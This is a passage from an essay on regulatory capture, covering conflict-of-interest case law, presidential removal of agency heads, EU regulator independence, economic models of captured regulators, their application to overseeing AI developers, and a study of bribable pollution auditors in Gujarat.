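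Where no statute prevented it, English judges applied the maxim that no one may judge his own cause, even to people they trusted. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decision by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham in the slightest. Cottenham was probably impartial, but the shares disqualified him because they meant he was not disinterested.

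American courts can apply the maxim that no one may judge his own case even against a statute, because the Constitution forbids a state to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned a village mayor near Cincinnati who tried Ed Tumey without a jury for possessing alcohol during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor also received $12 in costs, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. Such fees added about $100 a month to his salary. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that a trial is unfair if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to forget the burden of proof. Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had given in to the temptation, and the strength of the evidence against Tumey did not matter.

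In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that a mayor was tempted to convict defendants in his court even though he kept none of the fines. He had fined Clarence Ward $100 for two traffic offences. The fines went to the village, whose finances he was responsible for, and his court provided a large part of its revenue, about half in 1964. The Court also ruled that Ward's right to a new trial elsewhere did not cure the problem. It had earlier allowed a mayor in Xenia, Ohio, to impose fines because he had a fixed salary and little control over the city's budget.

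A regulator can sometimes keep the penalties it imposes. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously let a Labor Department office assess fines for illegal child labour and use the money to cover its enforcement costs. The official who assessed the fines acted more like a prosecutor than a judge, because an employer could contest them before a separate hearing officer. The fines also came to less than 1% of the office's budget.

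These cases all protect people whom an interested official might treat too harshly. A captured regulator is more likely to be too lenient, and a firm that benefits from leniency has no reason to sue. The Office of Thrift Supervision's interest in its fees was at least as large as many of the stakes the courts have condemned, but no bank would have complained about it. Members of the public usually cannot challenge leniency in court, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) judges presume that an agency's refusal to enforce the law is not reviewable.

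### Competitors on the board

The members of Alabama's Board of Optometry all had their own practices. They brought charges against optometrists who worked for Lee Optical, a chain, and could have revoked their licences. Nearly half the state's optometrists worked for companies, so a ruling that such employment was illegal might have sent many of their patients to the board members. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the members had too great a financial interest to hear the case, even though they would not receive a fee for convicting anyone.

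In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Court allowed competitors to write the rules. It upheld a Texas law that reserved four of the six seats on the state's optometry board for members of a professional association hostile to the chains. It reasoned that an optometrist has a right to a fair hearing if the board disciplines him, but no right to a board that sympathises with his way of doing business. This leaves a considerable gap, because the board can adopt a rule that shuts out a whole class of competitors without any hearing.

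Competition law partly fills this gap. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, chosen by other dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began whitening teeth at low prices, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers to stop. Most of the board's dentists then earned substantial fees from whitening. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board with illegally excluding rivals. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune.

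In *North Carolina Dental v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not participate in the market. North Carolina could therefore keep using its dentists' expertise as long as a supervisor from outside the market reviewed their decisions.

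Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that regulators can serve an industry without working in it, and that judges have no simple way to tell when an industry has captured a regulator. He was right about the first point, because the majority's test covers only current market participants and would miss a full-time official who hoped to join a dental company next year. But a court can establish who owns a dental practice much more easily than whether an official has such hopes.

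### Investigating and judging in one body

Agencies often investigate a firm, bring charges against it and then decide the case. Coke objected when the College's censors did something similar, but modern courts usually allow it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. After a closed hearing, the board planned a second one to decide whether to suspend his licence. Larkin argued that the board could not fairly judge charges that came from its own investigation.

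The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Byron White presumed that officials are honest, and required anyone who challenges them to show a serious risk of bias or prejudgment in their case. He pointed out that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge who issues a warrant has not gathered the evidence and loses little if the defendant goes free. A board that has spent a year investigating a doctor may look foolish if it clears him. Hobbes would have counted this interest in reputation as "honour", but the courts have not treated it as comparable to a share of the fines.

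### Vermeule's case against the maxim

The law professor Adrian Vermeule thinks courts and scholars give too much respect to the maxim that no one should judge their own case. In "Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa" (2012), he points out that American law often puts institutions in this position. Each house of Congress decides disputes over its members' elections, Congress sets its own pay, and Supreme Court justices decide for themselves whether to withdraw from cases. Vermeule argues that such arrangements can be sensible, because an outsider may know less, work less hard, or use the power to control the institution. He would weigh impartiality against other goods, such as expertise and institutional autonomy.

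Vermeule's argument is strongest when the alternative judge also has an interest. If the President decided who had won seats in Congress, he could fill it with his allies. But the House does not always judge its own elections fairly either. In 1985 its Democratic majority declared a Democrat the winner of an Indiana seat by four votes, after the state had certified his Republican opponent. Vermeule's examples show that lawmakers have often accepted a trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that the lawmakers were right to accept it.

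The cases above also suggest that one can often remove the stake and keep most of the benefit. The Ohio mayor's $12 did not add to his knowledge of liquor offences, and a fixed salary would have paid for his time just as well. North Carolina could keep its dentists as regulators and add a supervisor. Even Congress, which must set its own pay because nobody else controls the budget, has to wait for an election before a change takes effect. Vermeule's trade-off is harder to avoid when expertise and interest come from the same source, as they often do in frontier AI.

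### Dismissal by the President

The maxim, as courts apply it, offers little protection against political capture, because officials who yield to their minister receive no fee for doing so. Congress instead tried to protect regulators by limiting the President's power to remove them. Starting in 1887, it created commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, without citing any of these causes. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

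In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. Justice George Sutherland accepted that the President could fire purely executive officers at will, but said the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". He thought an official would not stay independent of someone who could fire him at will. Humphrey was an odd example of a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch said in 2026 that Humphrey had got the job through party loyalty, and perhaps through his close connections with timber companies that the FTC had investigated. Removal protection can shield an official from the President whether or not the official favours the industry.

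The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended this protection for the FTC on 29 June 2026, by 6 votes to 3. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts argued as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President.
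2. He cannot carry out the laws alone, so officers must exercise his power for him.
3. He can take responsibility for these officers only if he can dismiss those he no longer trusts.
4. Voters can then hold him responsible for everything the executive does.

Roberts relied on debates in the first Congress, in 1789, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a President dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. He found it easy to classify the FTC as executive because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in the government's name. He said that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court overruled it. He also denied that independent agencies were ever free of politics, and argued that if the President cannot control them, Congress will have more influence over them.

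Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that the Congress of 1789 never decided whether a statute could limit the President's reasons for dismissing an official. In her view, accountability to the President is only one value, and Congress may weigh it against impartiality and stability. The President already had other ways to influence the FTC, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget. She also noted that other safeguards depend on removal protection. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five members to come from one party, but after Trump dismissed the Democrats, only two Republicans were left.

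Roberts argued about who should answer for the FTC's decisions, and did not claim that the President is disinterested in them. His accountability argument is also weakest for decisions about a single firm. Voters judge a President on the economy, wars and much else, so they are unlikely to punish him for refusing one company a licence, and they cannot vote against him after his second term. Sotomayor's case that protected commissioners are impartial has difficulties too, since she observed that the FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. In Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter says independence lets commissioners decide on the merits, while James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, doubts these agencies were ever independent. The justices argued mostly from text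 and history, so neither opinion settles whether Slaughter or Burnham is right about how commissioners behave.

Gorsuch joined the majority but warned in his concurrence that the President can now direct all the powers Congress has given agencies, which write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law. A company out of favour with the White House might escape an investigation by the communications regulator, only for the FTC to outlaw one of its business practices. Congress would struggle to take the powers back because the President could veto the attempt. Gorsuch wants the courts to return them to Congress and to independent judges and juries.

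### The Federal Reserve and other possible exceptions

On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her lawsuit continued. Her term runs to 2038, and the law allows the President to dismiss a governor only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused her on social media of mortgage fraud, and a few days later Trump announced he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years.

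In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for Cook on the narrow ground that Trump had not followed the right procedure. He had to explain the evidence, give her a way to answer and set a deadline. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, called for a substantial threshold for "cause". He said a court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to the governor's work, so that a President cannot use any past misstep as a pretext for appointing someone more congenial.

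Lawyers have read the constitutional part of the decision differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court held the protection constitutional. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) describes the question as unresolved. The Court did find the protection constitutional, but it was ruling on a request to suspend a lower court's order, and the case was not over.

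Roberts justified the exception for the Federal Reserve by pointing to history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, also operated outside the President's control, because the founders feared political manipulation of the currency. This explains why the Federal Reserve might be special, but a President could want to punish a hostile broadcaster or help a friendly company just as much as he wants lower interest rates before an election.

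After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the heads of a regulator from dismissal at will if they write binding rules, enforce them and penalise firms. Sotomayor expects the ruling to affect dozens of agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. It said Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. It also left in place an older exception for some lower-ranking officers. Ordinary civil servants keep their legal protection, though Gorsuch notes that the government moved tens of thousands of jobs outside it in 2026. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the head of an office that only tested AI models and reported the results to Congress, but almost certainly not the head of one that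 could block the models' release.

The due-process cases remain in force, so a commissioner whom the President can dismiss at any time still may not judge a case in which she has a financial interest.

### "Complete independence" in the European Union

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled that some regulators must be free from the kind of control that Roberts thinks the US Constitution requires. An EU directive on personal data required member states to let supervisory authorities act with "complete independence". In Germany, the governments of the federal states oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that this was lawful because the directive required independence only from the companies.

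In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), the EU Court of Justice held that data protection authorities must be independent of the government as well as of the firms they supervise. A state government might have contracts with a company that handled personal data, want to use the company's databases for tax or policing, or favour a firm important to the local economy. The court thought the mere risk of interference was enough to compromise an authority's independence, because the authority might practise "prior compliance", making the decisions it expected the government to want without being ordered to. The ruling comes closer than any of the American removal cases to treating the state as an interested party.

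Germany also argued, much as Roberts later did, that officials need a chain of command leading to an elected government. The court answered that parliament can appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require reports, and that judges can review its decisions. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12, 2014), it ruled that a country may not end a data protection supervisor's term early by reorganising his office. Without that rule, a government could use a reorganisation to remove a supervisor it disliked.

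Another *Commission v Germany* case (C-718/18, 2021) concerned a German law that let the federal government decide by regulation how to calculate charges for using electricity and gas networks. The court ruled that EU law reserved such decisions for the national energy regulator, so the government could not prescribe the method. Germany objected that unelected officials would make political choices. The court replied that EU legislation already set out the aims and criteria, which limited the regulator's discretion.

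The energy judgment interprets particular EU laws and does not create a general right to an independent regulator. The court also assumes, without offering evidence, that independent authorities will act more objectively.

### Public power in private hands

Congress could try to avoid presidential control by giving a regulator's powers to a private body, but the Supreme Court restricted this in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A statute had let the largest coal producers, together with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Justice Sutherland, who had written *Humphrey's Executor* a year earlier, condemned the law because it gave power to people whose interests might be opposed to those of their competitors. He contrasted them with public officials, whom he called "presumptively disinterested". He did not test that presumption, which might not hold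 for an official who collects fees or needs to please a minister.

Congress soon passed a new coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in 1940, and still asks whether the private body is subordinate to a public one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it considered a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what telecoms companies must pay. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that this was lawful because the company advises the FCC, which makes the decisions. Even when such an arrangement is lawful, an agency that almost always accepts a private body's figures may have little control in practice.

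The issue is more serious when a private body can put a firm out of business. FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary and did not halt FINRA's proceedings altogether. Appeals courts have also disagreed about the enforcement powers of a private authority that Congress created for horse racing, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider those cases in light of *Consumers' Research*.

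Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, points out that the constitutional remedy can defeat the purpose of using a private body. Close supervision brings back the delays and approvals that Congress hoped to avoid, while loose supervision lets private people wield public power. The private body must also answer to a public agency whose heads the President can now dismiss at will under *Slaughter*, so a private regulator may be exposed to both its own industry and the White House.

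## Economic models of captured regulators

Courts look for a stake that an official already has, while economists ask how an industry could give an official a stake, how much it would pay to do so, and what the public would have to spend to prevent it. Economists can use a model to show that an arrangement would resist capture if people behaved in certain ways, but they need evidence from real agencies to show whether people do behave that way.

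Political scientists described capture before economists modelled it. In "The Marasmus of the ICC" (1952), Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was wasting away because it relied on one industry for political support. The groups that had wanted regulation had stopped supporting it, and the commission had come to favour the railroads, which defended it, over truck and barge companies. Huntington wanted to abolish it as an independent agency. Marver Bernstein extended the idea to other agencies in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that a young commission fights the industry with public support. It then loses the public's attention and learns to cooperate with the firms, and in old age it mostly protects the industry's existing arrangements. Bernstein's life cycle describes this decline but does little to explain why voters would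 repeatedly allow it.

### What industries want from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation usually serves an industry from the start, because the industry asked for it. An industry may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, legally fixed prices, or rules that hurt substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers) or help complementary products (such as bread).

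Stigler thought that most industries would rather have barriers against competitors than cash subsidies, since newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He reckoned that refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if they had not had to share it with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since 1938.

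Consumers greatly outnumber oil companies, but each had little reason to study import quotas. The $5 billion cost came to only about $25 per American, while a refiner had millions at stake. Voters also can't vote on quotas separately, because they choose a representative who will decide hundreds of questions. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes determined opponents of all ten and gains few grateful supporters. The industry can offer the politician's party votes, campaign money and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that concentrated industries do this best, because in an industry with many firms, each hopes the others will pay for the lobbying.

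In Stigler's account, even an industry that wins favorable regulation does not get everything it wants. Politicians give small firms more than their share. For example, the smallest oil refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Official procedures cause expensive delays, and outsiders influence decisions, as when small towns obtain television channels that broadcasters would rather have put elsewhere.

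Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks, and where the roads were good. The data broadly fit these predictions. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

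The Texas and Louisiana rules are hard to explain as road safety measures. The rest of the evidence is less clear, because a state trying only to protect its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better ones. The weight limits also burdened truckers for the benefit of their rivals, so they show organised interests influencing the law rather than an industry controlling its own regulator. Federal licensing of truckers is closer to this kind of control. The number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although the industry was carrying far more freight and thousands of applicants wanted to join it.

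Stigler's second test used the year in which each state first licensed each of 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was large or concentrated in cities, since such groups can organise more easily. All nine statistically significant results had the expected sign, but 13 others were not significant, and Stigler himself said the results were not robust. He also found that members of licensed professions were less likely to work for businesses, which have a reason to resist licensing if it raises the salaries they pay. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, criticises his regressions as very basic and lacking robustness checks. His evidence that small groups usually win is less persuasive than his explanation of why they would.

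### Peltzman's compromise

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, asked why an industry that could influence its regulator would not get a monopoly price. In "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), he assumed that a regulator chooses a price to maximise political support, M(p, π). Support falls as the price p rises, because consumers resent it, and rises with the industry's profit π, because firms reward regulators who help them. Profit increases with the price up to the level a monopolist would choose, then decreases.

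The regulator does best where

M<sub>p</sub> + M<sub>π</sub> × dπ/dp = 0.

Here M<sub>p</sub> is the (negative) effect of a small price rise on support, M<sub>π</sub> is the (positive) effect of a little more profit on support, and dπ/dp is the extra profit from a higher price. At the monopoly price dπ/dp is zero, so the regulator gains support by lowering the price slightly, which pleases consumers and barely reduces profit. At a price that only covers costs, a small increase usually wins more support through higher profit than it loses among consumers. The regulator's best price is therefore normally between the two.

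Suppose a product costs 20 per unit to make and people buy 120 − p units at price p. Profit is highest, at 2,500, when the price is 70. Cutting the price to 69 reduces profit by only 1. If each unit of profit wins the regulator one unit of support, and each unit added to the price loses 50, support is greatest at a price of 45, where the firm makes a profit of 1,875. The regulator would allow the full monopoly price only if higher prices lost no support, and would force the price down to cost only if each unit added to the price lost at least 100 units of support.

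Peltzman's model predicts partial capture, though the firm in this example still keeps three quarters of the monopoly profit. The regulator is not disinterested even when he compromises, because every decision serves his political survival. He sets a moderate price because both consumers and firms can punish him. If consumers lost interest or firms stopped contributing, he would change the price even if he had learned nothing new about what was good for the public. An observer who saw only his moderate decisions could mistake him for a fair regulator.

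### An agency that can hide evidence

Everyone in Peltzman's model knows how much profit a price will bring. In practice, firms know their own costs and governments often do not. Jean Tirole dealt with this in "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986), a model with three levels: a principal who sets the terms, a supervisor who gathers information, and an agent who does the work. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, turned these into Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly firm. The model, which they published in a journal in 1991, works as follows:

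1. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive. Congress sees only the final bill, and can't tell an expensive technology from a lack of effort.
2. Congress must offer terms that even a high-cost firm would accept. A low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs and make an extra profit.
3. The agency investigates. It may find proof of the true costs or may find nothing. It can hide proof, but it cannot invent any.
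4. If the agency finds that costs are low, the firm offers it part of the extra profit for keeping quiet. A benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than $1, since bribes are illegal and favours are an inefficient way to pay someone.
5. Congress foresees this and promises the agency a reward for reporting, at least as valuable as the most that the firm could offer.

Laffont and Tirole note that, besides cash, the firm can offer future jobs or friendship, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help politicians who have influence over it. In the solution of their model, the agency accepts none of these because the reward for reporting evidence is large enough. The public still pays for that reward, and Congress has a reason to change its policy towards the firm so that there is less to gain from hiding evidence. Tirole called observed collusion the "tip of the iceberg"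 because the rules and policies that exist to prevent it may be much more expensive. The threat of capture could therefore be costly even at an agency with no scandals.

Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, illustrates this drawback with a simpler model. Suppose that a low-cost firm can make a unit for 6 and a high-cost firm for 10, and that the government would order 25 units from a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm posing as high-cost would gain 4 on each unit, or 100 in total. If the government ordered only 20 units from any firm that claimed high costs, the deception would be worth 80, and a smaller reward would be enough to make the agency report it. But when costs are in fact high, the public gets only 20 units instead of 25. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress similarly reduces the value of the secret by paying firms closer to their actual costs, which gives them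 less reason to save money.

In Stigler's theory, an interest group's power depends on how much it has at stake and how easily it can organise. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) adds that a group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance. In the paper's model, a group can pay an agency only to withhold information from Congress, so a group that wants the facts to come out gains nothing by paying.

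Two assumptions limit the model's use. The first is that Congress wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole concede is an oversimplification. A government that wants a finding hidden will not offer a reward for reporting it, so the model has no remedy for political capture. The second is that the agency's chance of finding evidence depends only on its budget. A real agency that wanted to please a firm could avoid looking, so it would have no evidence to hide.

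### One official or two

If Congress can't do much to reduce what the firm would gain from hiding a finding, it can make silence more expensive to buy. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding a finding is worth 100 to a firm and that each unit it pays is worth 0.3 to an official. If only one official knows about the finding, the firm's highest possible offer is worth 30 to him, so he will report the finding if the reward is above 30.

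If two officials have the same finding, the government can offer a single reward to whoever reports it, to be shared if both do. The firm gains nothing unless both keep quiet, and each official knows he could have the whole reward if he alone reported. The firm must therefore offer each official a bribe worth the full reward, although the government would pay that reward only once. If the reward is 16, a bribe worth that much to one official costs the firm about 53, and bribing both costs about 107, which is more than the secret is worth. Any reward above 15 is enough to make bribing both officials unprofitable.

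If the two officials bargain jointly, the advantage disappears. They can get only one reward between them by reporting, so with a reward of 16 the firm can buy their silence for about 53 and keep the rest of the 100. The government must again offer a reward of more than 30.

Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999) argues that splitting tasks and methods of monitoring between regulators leaves each with less discretion to abuse. The main result assumes that the regulators propose the secret deals and that these deals are "safe", meaning the firm would accept them whatever its true characteristics. The result still holds when the firm's preferences or the order of events change, provided the deals remain safe.

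The two officials in the example know they have the same evidence. In Laffont's version of the model, each regulator has a separate source of information and must decide whether to make a deal without knowing what the other has found. Each expects the other to report any proof it has, in which case a bribe would be wasted. Suppose each source has an independent 50% chance of producing proof against a low-cost firm, and keep the figures of 100 and 0.3. A single regulator with both sources would find proof 75% of the time and have to be paid 30 each time, for an average cost of 22.5. With two regulators, the government can pay 30 when exactly one reports and nothing when both do, which costs 15 on average. If their sources always agreed, the government could promise 30 to a lone reporter and never have to pay it, because both regulators would report whenever either did.

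Laffont calls it naive to assume that separated regulators won't collude, and says that perfect collusion brings back the disadvantages of having one regulator. He suggests giving them different information, since it is harder to collude secretly when neither knows what information the other has. He also warns against making agencies supervise each other, because they can then trade favours easily. Bodin's advice to have the king's deputies watch one another carries this risk. A second regulator also needs its own budget, and some economists think that specialised regulators are easier to win over. If both regulators share the industry's outlook, as Kwak fears, they may stay silent without any bargaining.

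Other models support separation in particular circumstances. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, conclude that when a firm's activities could cause an accident, having different bodies monitor it before and after an accident makes a later investigation more likely and helps prevent capture. This is plausible, since an agency that missed the danger may not want to investigate its own mistake. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, finds that separating corruptible regulators is best when the regulated projects are large.

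The effect of dividing authority between two regulators also depends on whether a project needs approval from both or only one. Laffont uses work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz on officials who are honest but make mistakes. Suppose each regulator independently approves 10% of bad projects and rejects 10% of good ones. If a project needs both approvals, 1% of bad projects get through and 19% of good ones fail. If either approval is enough, 19% of bad projects get through and 1% of good ones fail. Laffont concludes that requiring both approvals makes sense where mistakes do serious harm. Requiring both also makes capture by a firm harder, because the firm must win over both regulators, but a government that wants to block a company it dislikes needs to influence only one.

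### Two partisan investigators

In "Advocates" (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole considered how to motivate investigators to look for evidence. They assumed that one can't observe how hard an investigator searches and can reward her only according to the final decision. There may be evidence for change in either direction, such as banning a product or promoting it. If the investigation produces evidence for neither change, or for both, the decision-maker leaves things as they are.

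Suppose each search has a 60% chance of success, and a single neutral investigator receives 100 if the decision changes in either direction. If she searches on one side only, her expected reward is 60. If she searches on both sides, two successes cancel each other, so she is paid only when exactly one search succeeds. The chance of that is 48%, so her expected reward falls to 48, even before counting the effort of the second search. Rewarding her when nothing changes would be no better, because she could then collect the money without searching.

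Using two opposing advocates avoids this problem. Each receives 100 if the decision goes his way. If both search, each has a 24% chance of winning (60% × 40%), compared with none if he does nothing. Each will therefore search if he values the effort at less than 24. Neither worries about spoiling the other's case. Laffont gives the example of a finance ministry that looks for reasons not to spend money, while the industry and transport ministries look for reasons to spend it.

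This is an argument against expecting the same person to investigate and to judge neutrally. In the model, the investigators have an obvious stake in the result, but the person who decides need not have one. The argument is also a reason, apart from fairness, to be uneasy about bodies like Wisconsin's medical board, which investigated a doctor and then judged him.

Advocates also have drawbacks. Each has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the arrangement works well only if the opponent has a decent chance of finding it. A small public office has less chance of doing so than a company with hundreds of engineers and exclusive access to its product. If the two advocates make a deal, the decision-maker may learn less than a conscientious neutral investigator would have told her.

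### Criticisms of the models

The legal historian William Novak argues in "A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture", a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's collection, that Americans had long worried about private interests corrupting public power, and that reformers around 1900 wanted commissions partly because they thought business already controlled legislatures and courts. Madison's complaint in 1787 about lawmakers who judge their own causes supports him. Novak therefore objects to the story that reformers naively trusted regulators until economists discovered capture. His history does not refute the logic of any economic model. But if reformers created commissions in response to capture elsewhere, evidence that firms influence a commission does not by itself show that abolishing it would reduce their influence.

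Testing the theories has been difficult. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture the most promising account of regulation, but saw significant weaknesses in the theory and the research behind it. One weakness is that an economist can explain almost any result afterwards, by attributing high prices to powerful producers or low prices to powerful consumers. To test Peltzman's model properly, researchers would need to measure how much support each side could give, and do so before they saw what the regulator did.

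Uncaptured regulators can also produce the patterns that critics take as signs of capture. In "Protection without Capture" (2004), Daniel Carpenter modelled a regulator that learns about new products and worries about its reputation if it approves a dangerous one. Established firms can gain an advantage from such a regulator without buying influence. Faster approvals for familiar firms would therefore be weak evidence that those firms control the agency.

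Later events did not fit Stigler's general rule well. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, over the objections of most firms in both industries. Peltzman later argued that rising costs had already eroded much of what airlines gained from regulation, so they had less to defend. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's more recent view that capture seems to fit trucking and occupational licensing, but that environmental regulation, which was expanding as Stigler wrote, is harder to explain.

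In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a useful explanation of how some rules pass despite an industry's opposition. The regulations in Stigler's examples give large benefits to a few firms and spread the cost over many consumers. Pollution rules instead put the cost on a few firms and spread the benefits over many people. Each person gains only a little, so someone has to rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster. These rules remain vulnerable after they pass because the firms stay interested longer than the public does.

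The models also simplify officials' motives. Laffont and Tirole's agency values income and dislikes some ways of receiving it, but real officials may also care about protecting people or about their standing among other professionals. A model can include some of these motives. If an official with a conscience values each unit of a bribe at 0.05 instead of 0.3, the reward in the example above needs to exceed only 5. It is harder to model an official who sincerely believes the industry is right, because the firm does not have to pay him anything.

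Concern for its reputation can also give an agency a strong reason to resist an industry, even if nobody pays it to. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argued that the US Food and Drug Administration gained much of its authority over drug companies from its reputation among scientists, doctors, politicians and the public. Laffont mentions a model by Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Tirole in which giving agencies separate missions makes it easier to use reputation as an incentive. An agency that must both promote an industry and keep it safe can excuse a safety failure by pointing to the industry's growth, so outsiders find it harder to judge its work.

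### Applying the models to AI developers

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's reasoning to AI without a formal model. He argues that large technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them, because they have much to gain from special AI laws while the costs are spread thinly over everybody else. He would rely mainly on courts applying existing law on fraud, injury and contracts. Stigler's theory gives a reason to be suspicious of a licence that the leading developers welcome. But the same developers can use their advantages to stop a law that would cost them money, so the absence of regulation may also result from their influence. Courts also usually act after somebody has been harmed, and they may learn little about a danger that only the developer has studied.

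Laffont and Tirole's model fits one part of AI oversight fairly well. If a tester finds that an AI model can break into a certain kind of computer system, someone else can repeat the test, so the finding is close to the hard evidence that Laffont and Tirole assume. Whether a developer's safeguards are good enough is more a matter of opinion. An official who wants to please the developer can take a generous view of them without hiding anything, so a reward for reporting evidence would not stop him.

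Paying officials enough to report findings is also difficult. If hiding a finding saved a developer $1 billion, and each dollar it spent on an official was worth 30 cents to him, the reward for reporting would have to exceed $300 million, which is far more than any civil service pays its inspectors. A government could more easily have a second team test the same model, or restrict the jobs officials take later so that a company's favours are worth less to them. It could also reduce what the developer stands to lose, for example by limiting a model to certain customers instead of banning it. The developer would then have less reason to want the finding hidden, but also less reason to make the model safe before the test.

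## Experiments on inspectors and conflicts of interest

In the economic models, an inspector weighs what a firm offers him against the reward for honesty and the risk of getting caught. Experimenters can test this by changing the incentives for some inspectors but not others. In Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported much more honestly once the plants they checked no longer chose or paid them. Laboratory studies suggest that such a reform would still leave some bias, because people who have taken a side often believe their own slanted judgments.

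### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards, and ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to have an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

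Plants, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in interviews for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that the system worked badly. Some said a plant could buy a report for 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have done all the measurements they reported. Plants could also shop around, so auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work.

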